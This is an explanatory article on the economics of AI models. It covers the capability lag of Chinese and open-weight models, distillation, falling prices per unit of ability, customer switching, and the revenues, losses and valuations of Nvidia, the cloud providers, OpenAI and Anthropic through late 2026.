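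Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the time of the analysis, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Epoch AI's newer data shows that Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, after nine months.

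### One model, several lags

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of rule. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model. Several groups, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared it with earlier closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis.

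| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, other cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

All four lags start at the matched model's release. AISI's lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it found for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

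Cloutier and colleagues argue that rivals are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023 to July 2024), 8.5 months to match o1's first version, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, so the time roughly halved with each era.

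Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the first is doubtful. Mistral released its open-weight Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and reported that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks. Using that release shortens the first delay to nine months, so the delay no longer halves between the first era and the second. In the third era, the delay is six months if we start from GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5.

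Even if the trend is real, it doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's finding that the lag has grown slightly. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long rivals take to match the model that opened an era, and the leaders release newer models in the meantime. In the latest era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first. A rival can therefore match a given model sooner than before and still be just as far behind the newest one.

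CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading models and level with GPT-5. Its chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that Artificial Analysis' index shows a fairly constant gap. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to get a particular result.

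A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in performance. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

### Distillation and hidden models

Published lags probably understate how far followers are behind. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro seemed only two months behind. It did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a mostly private set of visual puzzles and 44% to 78% on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language.

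Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may be one reason for such uneven results, because it transfers some skills much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on R1's answers. The small model came fairly close to R1 on MATH, scoring 83.9% to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond it did little better than guessing, scoring 33.8% to R1's 71.5%.

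The essay estimates that distillation can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute, but probably not the tenfold one that many Chinese developers face. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. In September 2026, three US agencies alleged that six Chinese developers had distilled US companies' models on a large scale without permission (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). China rejects the allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

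If followers depend on the leaders' answers, the leaders can partly control the lag. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data distillation campaigns collect by 90% to 99%. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that these defences, together with export controls on chips, could lengthen the Chinese lag to nine months. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. It is too early to tell how much of that gap comes from the defences, since developers may have collected training data before the defences took effect.

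Unreleased models also distort the figures. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic's Mythos was ready in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before the company released Fable 5. Suppose a leader holds a finished model for four months before releasing it, and four months after that release a rival matches it with a model that it releases as soon as it is ready. The measured lag is four months, but the leader had the ability eight months before the rival. Eight months is the better measure of the leader's technical lead, but four is the right figure for studying prices, because customers can't buy an unreleased model.

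### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1 and six and a half weeks after o1's full release. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1's scores were close to o1's.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.7% | 71.5% |

Using a broader set of tests, Cloutier and colleagues found R1 12.1 points behind on a 100-point scale. They say it truly caught up only with an updated version in May. They also say nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. Still, R1 showed that a rival could reproduce OpenAI's new method in months, even though OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked.

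DeepSeek estimated that training V3, the base model from which it made R1, cost $5.6 million. It multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. News reports often used this figure to say that R1 had cost less than $6 million. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated. It also excludes salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

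The experiments left out of DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure can cost more than the final training run. Epoch AI reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), used much more computing power on experiments than on final training. It considers many claims about how cheap R1 was overstated, but still estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute. Its figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek was efficient, but a newcomer could not have achieved the same result with $5.6 million.

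On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut the company's value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips, and OpenAI had no listed shares to sell. But R1 was better evidence about OpenAI's ability to keep a method to itself than about demand for chips, since a developer that learns to do more with each chip may buy just as many. Nvidia's shares were above their old level by the summer.

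DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, 27 times as much. Eleven days after R1 appeared, OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3-mini is within about a point of o1. OpenAI's price for roughly o1's level of ability had therefore fallen by more than 90% in two months. OpenAI had already announced o3-mini in December, so R1 didn't cause the release, but it may have influenced the price.

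### Tracking the price of a fixed ability

To measure how fast AI is getting cheaper, researchers choose a fixed score on a benchmark, such as GPT-4's, and find the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of that price. The price of the best model is a poor measure because the product keeps changing.

In March 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of about 50. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. At the slowest rate, the price halves every 3.8 months, and at the fastest, every five weeks.

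The steepest price falls were also the most recent, so they were measured over short periods and may be as misleading as the rate of 56 points a year calculated from the MMLU scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Developers can also train small models for a particular benchmark, which lowers the price of a given score more than the price of useful work.

Later work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, tried to separate the causes. The price of a task is the product of three things:

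price = markup × hardware cost per operation × operations per task

To reduce the influence of markups, the study looked only at open-weight models, because many companies sell access to the same weights and competition keeps prices close to cost. It divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs and attributed the rest, about threefold a year, to better methods. For example, if the total fall is sixfold, with threefold from better methods and 1.4-fold from cheaper hardware, thinner markups would account for the remaining 1.4-fold.

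Who profits from falling prices depends on why they fall. A developer can lower its price without hurting its margin if better methods or chips have cut its costs. But if competition forces it to reduce its markup, customers save money at the developer's expense. Markup cuts can also lower prices only so far, because a company can't sell below cost indefinitely.

Buyers of Meta's recent models can save a lot by accepting slightly less ability. Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder, from October 2026, at 44 on its index. Muse Ember, which Meta had added by 9 November, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task, so a business whose work needs only a 36 has little reason to pay for Wonder. Because the two models differ in ability, this gap doesn't mean that prices fell fiftyfold in a month. Measuring the fall would require comparing Ember with the cheapest earlier model that scored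 36.

Most published prices are per token, but a bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If the price drops from $10 to $2 per million tokens while the output per task grows from 5,000 tokens to 50,000, the cost of a task doubles from 5 to 10 cents. This is partly why frontier models became more expensive to run while the abilities of older models became cheap.

Even models of similar ability can be hard to compare on price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, whose price was less than half of V4 Pro's for new input but about 30% higher for output. On tasks that both solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

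### Do customers actually switch?

A cheap rival puts pressure on a leader's price only if customers are willing to use it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, studied this with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models through one connection. The most-used models and the most-used model makers changed often. No single model led in every kind of use, and people kept buying less capable models after better ones came out.

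They also made a preliminary estimate of how strongly use responds to price. The elasticity was slightly above one, which means that a 10% price cut raises use by a little more than 10%, so total spending hardly changes. If that held for larger cuts, a developer that halved its price would earn about the same revenue but pay to generate about twice as many tokens. The estimate covers only short-run responses, so it leaves out new products that cheaper models may lead companies to develop over several years.

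By July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios explains that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one and could charge much less than OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

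OpenRouter's data overstate how freely customers switch between models, because the service exists to make switching easy. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude don't reach it through OpenRouter. The data also don't show what it would cost a company to switch, and counting tokens gives cheap models more weight than measuring spending would.

Some customers stay with a leader even when a rival's model scores higher. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, yet SemiAnalysis' staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They say this is partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around the model and partly because benchmarks fail to capture real work. The tools give Anthropic an advantage that a rival can't remove by matching a score, while the gap between benchmarks and real work means the rival hasn't fully caught up.

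## Which companies have earned the returns so far?

Nvidia, a chipmaker, has earned the largest clear profits from language models. In the quarter to late October 2026, it earned $65 billion after tax, more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in a nearly identical quarter. Both developers made operating losses.

A payment for AI can pass through four kinds of company. For example, a law firm subscribes to an application, whose maker pays a developer to use its model. The developer rents computers from a cloud provider, which buys chips from a chipmaker. Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue left after the direct cost of supplying its product. Operating profit is the amount left after research, marketing and other running costs as well. Market value is what investors would pay for the whole company, so it depends mostly on the profits they expect later.

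### Chips

| Nvidia's quarter to late October | Revenue | Gross margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.9 billion | 53.6% | $0.7 billion |
| 2023 | $18.1 billion | 74.0% | $9.2 billion |
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% | $19.3 billion |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | $31.9 billion |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $65.3 billion |

The first two rows come from NVIDIA's results at the time, the 2024 and 2025 rows from NVIDIA (2025), and the last row from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

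Nvidia's gross margin of 75% means customers pay $4 for something that costs it $1 to supply. The margin jumped in the year after ChatGPT's launch and then hardly moved while sales grew more than sixfold. AMD and Google also make AI chips, so either Nvidia's chips have stayed well ahead or its rivals can't make enough of theirs. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, which would be the first clear fall in this series. Nvidia's market value was about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025.

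Some of the demand comes from companies that Nvidia helps to fund. Nvidia holds $109.7 billion of investments in other companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains*. Anthropic (2026) announced that Nvidia was also one of seven suppliers that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale in November 2026. A supplier that funds its customers can make demand look stronger than it is, but the amounts are too small to explain Nvidia's growth. If Anthropic spent the whole $26 billion on Nvidia's chips, that would be less than a quarter of what Nvidia sells in three months.

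### Cloud providers

Amazon's cloud revenue grew from $91 billion in 2023 to $129 billion in 2025, and the unit's operating margin rose from 27% to 35%, according to the company's annual results. Google's cloud revenue grew from $33 billion to $59 billion over the same period, and its operating margin rose from 5% to 24%. Neither company reports a gross margin for its cloud unit, and neither unit has a separate market value because investors can't buy it on its own. Both units also sell ordinary storage and computing, so outsiders can't tell how much of the profit comes from language models.

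Cloud providers have to buy computers before they can rent them out. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, which Fortune collected in October, total as much as $740 billion. That is nearly seven times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their third-quarter rate, though the four companies also use the equipment for their own products and other customers.

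This spending reduces profits gradually, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its working life. A company that pays $60 billion for machines it expects to last six years records a cost of $10 billion in the first year, but its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) falls by the full $60 billion at once. By late October 2026, the building boom had pushed the free cash flow of Alphabet and Meta below zero, according to The Next Web. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported that Meta was also trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares. The cloud profits of 2025 therefore leave out most of the cost of machines that the providers have already bought, and it isn't yet clear that those machines will earn back their cost.

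The providers also profit from developers through their marketplaces and shareholdings. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values each of their stakes at more than $100 billion at the offer price.

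### Model developers

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could list its shares. OpenAI is still private, but the blogger Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. After the Financial Times verified them, he published them on his blog, Where's Your Ed At, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| Company and period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating loss |
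|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | 28% | $8.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 43% | $20.9 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | n/a | $10.9 billion |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | n/a | n/a |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | n/a | $3.0 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | n/a | $8.1 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | n/a | $0.6 billion |

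The best available revenue figure for OpenAI in 2023 is $2 billion, an annualised figure (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) from the investment research firm Sacra. The gross margins in the table are calculated from the cost of revenue that TechSpot reports from the leaked accounts. Sacra gives a lower margin of 33%. Anthropic's yearly figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

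From the start of 2024 to September 2026, the two companies had operating losses of about $63 billion, roughly what Nvidia earns in three months. That total excludes OpenAI's losses in the first quarter of 2026.

News reports often gave much larger losses for Anthropic, such as $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could exchange for shares. As investors came to value the company more highly, the notes became worth more, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. The charge involved no cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI's $38.5 billion net loss in 2025 also includes large charges from its conversion into a for-profit company (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring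 losses as it prepares to go public*).

Anthropic's biggest expense is computing power. According to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and $1.72 in the third. Sacra warns that this ratio doesn't give a gross margin, because the spending also covers work other than answering customers' requests. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated the gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter.

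The fall in the third quarter came mainly from $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice and high prices. Anthropic says in the filing that customers consistently want more than it has the computing power to supply, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Scarce computing power lets a developer charge its customers more, but it also let Anthropic's suppliers raise their prices. Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar it took in that quarter on computing.

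Competition also reduced Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without these reductions, the same use would have produced revenue growth of about 52% instead of 47%. But the lower prices probably attracted some of that use, so the true loss was smaller.

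Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases to secure cheaper capacity, with about half the cost falling before December 2030. Tully found that the company can't cancel 70% of the largest contracts by value. Anthropic will still owe the money if sales disappoint, so these contracts shift much of the risk of overbuilding from the cloud providers to Anthropic.

### Companies that build on the models

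Application makers disclose the least about their finances, and most of what they disclose is revenue. Jasper, which sold a writing assistant based on OpenAI's models, reached a valuation of $1.5 billion in October 2022. ChatGPT, released the next month, did much of the same work for free, and Jasper laid off staff the following summer.

Cursor, the coding company that built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, has done far better. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, when investors valued it at $29.3 billion. But it has bought much of its product from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing coding tools. Its revenue doesn't show how much of each sale it keeps, and it doesn't publish its gross margin. Its decision to build its own model suggests that paying OpenAI and Anthropic was expensive.

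### Did the company with the best model gain share?

If customers went to whichever company had the best model, a company's share of revenue should rise while it leads and fall when a rival overtakes it. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have usable figures, because Google doesn't report its revenue from models separately. The leaders in the table come mainly from Epoch AI's index.

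| Period | Leader among public models | OpenAI's growth | Anthropic's growth | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | × 10 | n/a | n/a |
| 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic close, then OpenAI | × 3 | × 9 | 9% |
| 2025 | Mostly OpenAI, then Google from November | × 3.5 | × 12 | 26% |
| January to September 2026 | OpenAI in spring, Anthropic narrowly from June | nearly × 3 | × 13 | 60% |

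(OpenAI's growth for 2023 and 2024 compares annualised revenue, and its figure for 2026 covers only the third quarter.)

OpenAI's tenfold growth in 2023 fits the idea, since GPT-4 was well ahead. The next two years don't fit it, because OpenAI led for most of 2024 and 2025, yet Anthropic grew about three times as fast. Some of that difference is because a small company can multiply its sales more easily than a large one. But size can't explain 2026, when Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months rose by about $31 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue over the same months.

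The quarterly figures for 2026 fit even less well.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 45% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 63% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the first quarter and again in the second. Most of that growth came before the June release of Claude Fable 5, the company's first model to top Epoch AI's index in 2026. After that release, Anthropic stopped gaining on OpenAI.

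Accounting explains part of the gap between the two companies. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of its partner sales, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came through cloud partners, they would have to keep about 82% of that half to bring Anthropic's revenue down to OpenAI's $10 billion, which is implausible. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full would also narrow the gap, but OpenAI hasn't published those sales. The accounting difference matters less for the trend, as long as each company keeps counting the same way.

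### Why Anthropic grew

A model's rank in the skill that customers pay for probably matters more than its overall rank. Anthropic's models have often been better at coding than their general scores predict, and its coding tool helped it overtake OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Coding also brings in more revenue because programmers use models heavily and Anthropic mostly charges by use. A coding agent that works for an hour brings in far more than a person who asks a few questions. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900.

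Other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic sells through three large cloud companies, so a business can often buy its models from a supplier it already uses. It also focused on selling to businesses, while most of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Since customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, its growth in any quarter depended partly on how much computing power it could get.

That last point makes the third-quarter slowdown harder to explain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it mainly to models that were weaker in practical use, if not on tests. He writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable had problems with how it retained customers' data, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both out by early June, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the quarter ending that month. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra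 in September, but Sacra reports that the company's annualised revenue had already grown 35% between the start of July and mid-August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* also mentions OpenAI's aggressive price cuts and its agents. Price, quality and lack of capacity all changed within a few months, so the figures can't separate their effects.

### OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek

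OpenAI has kept its lead among consumers even when its model was not the best. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, ChatGPT's users did not leave in large numbers. Most of them ask for things that several models do well, so a few extra points on a hard test matter little to them. They also know the name and have their past conversations there. Keeping these users has brought in revenue but not yet profit, since OpenAI has to pay for the computing power used to answer free users' questions. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in about $1 billion a year, about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

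Google's researchers invented the transformer, but OpenAI launched the first chatbot that hundreds of millions of people used. One explanation is that Google had more to lose, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from the search advertisements that supply most of its income. Google has since earned a good deal from the technology through its cloud business and, on paper, through its stake in Anthropic, a rival developer.

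People often cite DeepSeek as a company that built a strong model but earned almost nothing from it. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that a single day's usage would have brought in $562,027 if every user had paid R1's full price. That is about $205 million a year, or 1.6% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower because its app was free and it gave discounts at night.

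DeepSeek's low revenue is what the pricing example predicts for a model that only matches its rival, so it doesn't show that better models fail to earn more. DeepSeek also let other companies run the model for free, had limited access to advanced chips, and faced customers who did not want to send their data to China. Any of these could have kept its revenue low even if R1 had been the best model available.

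In these cases, a lead in capability helped most when it was in work that businesses pay for by the hour and the company could supply what those businesses wanted. Anthropic grew in 2025 without a lead on general tests, and Google's lead on them in the last weeks of that year wasn't enough to produce growth. Two companies and four periods are too few to measure how much a lead is worth.

### What investors expected in 2023

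In January 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the essay *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?* by Matt Bornstein, Guido Appenzeller and Martin Casado. They wrote that suppliers of chips and cloud computing were taking most of the money. Application makers were growing quickly but had trouble keeping customers and earning good margins, and most model developers had yet to reach large commercial scale. They saw nothing that would reliably protect profits in the market as a whole, though they thought Nvidia's position was strong.

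Nvidia's results since then support them. They also guessed that developers spent about half of their revenue on cloud computing. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and 58% in the third, so the guess still looks about right for one of the two largest developers.

The essay was less useful for predicting how the developers would do. A reader in 2023 could easily have concluded from it that they would remain small, but within four years two of them had a combined revenue of $27 billion a quarter. Google's "no moat" memo, leaked that spring, was less accurate than the essay about what customers would pay for.

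The essay deserves only some of the credit for being right about chips, because much of it described the market of the time rather than predicting a later one. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind the essay, also had a financial interest in its conclusion. The firm makes money by backing start-ups, and founders are more likely to start companies in a market that no one dominates.

### Value that users don't pay for

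Company accounts leave out consumer surplus, the value users get beyond the price they pay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI in the Wall Street Journal in August 2025. In an online experiment, they found that people would want an average of $98 to go without these tools for a month. With about 82 million American adults using the tools, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024.

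Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI that year. That revenue and the users' surplus together came to $104 billion, so the companies received about 7% of the value. They kept less as profit, since OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money. This is in line with Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators in general keep 2.2% of the value they create, although his figure covers profits over many years.

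The estimate is rough, partly because an average can depend heavily on a few people who name very high sums. Those sums were also for losing every such tool at once, which no single company could charge for, because a user who lost ChatGPT could switch to Gemini. The surplus excludes what businesses gain, which would raise the total, and any harm to people other than the user, which would lower it. Even if the true figure were a quarter as large, users would still have received more than three times what the companies took in.

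### What the share prices assume

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and raised $93.5 billion in the largest share sale on record. On the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, the shares closed at $97.17. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company was worth $1.27 trillion at that price, or $1.75 trillion counting shares that staff and others have the right to receive later. By the end of the week the company was worth $1.6 trillion, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

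At these values, investors are betting on profits that Anthropic hasn't made. If they eventually value the company at 25 times its yearly profit, it would need a profit of $70 billion a year to be worth $1.75 trillion. That is slightly more than its entire yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes the cost of shares given to staff, is running at about $10 billion a year.

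OpenAI's value rose from about $86 billion around the end of 2023 to $1.25 trillion in the funding round it was completing in November 2026. Its annualised revenue grew faster over the same period, from $2 billion to about $50 billion. Investors still expect large profits from OpenAI, but the price they pay has fallen from about 43 times annualised revenue, when GPT-4 had no equal, to about 25 times.

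Analysts' valuations of Anthropic also differ widely. PitchBook valued it at $79 a share and Morningstar at $92, while Melius Research set a target of $155 within two years. The early investors have made enormous gains at any of these prices. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each hold about $25 billion of shares, and each of the seven co-founders has more than $20 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, and the co-founders and largest holders up to a year, so how much they will collect depends on the share price in 2027.
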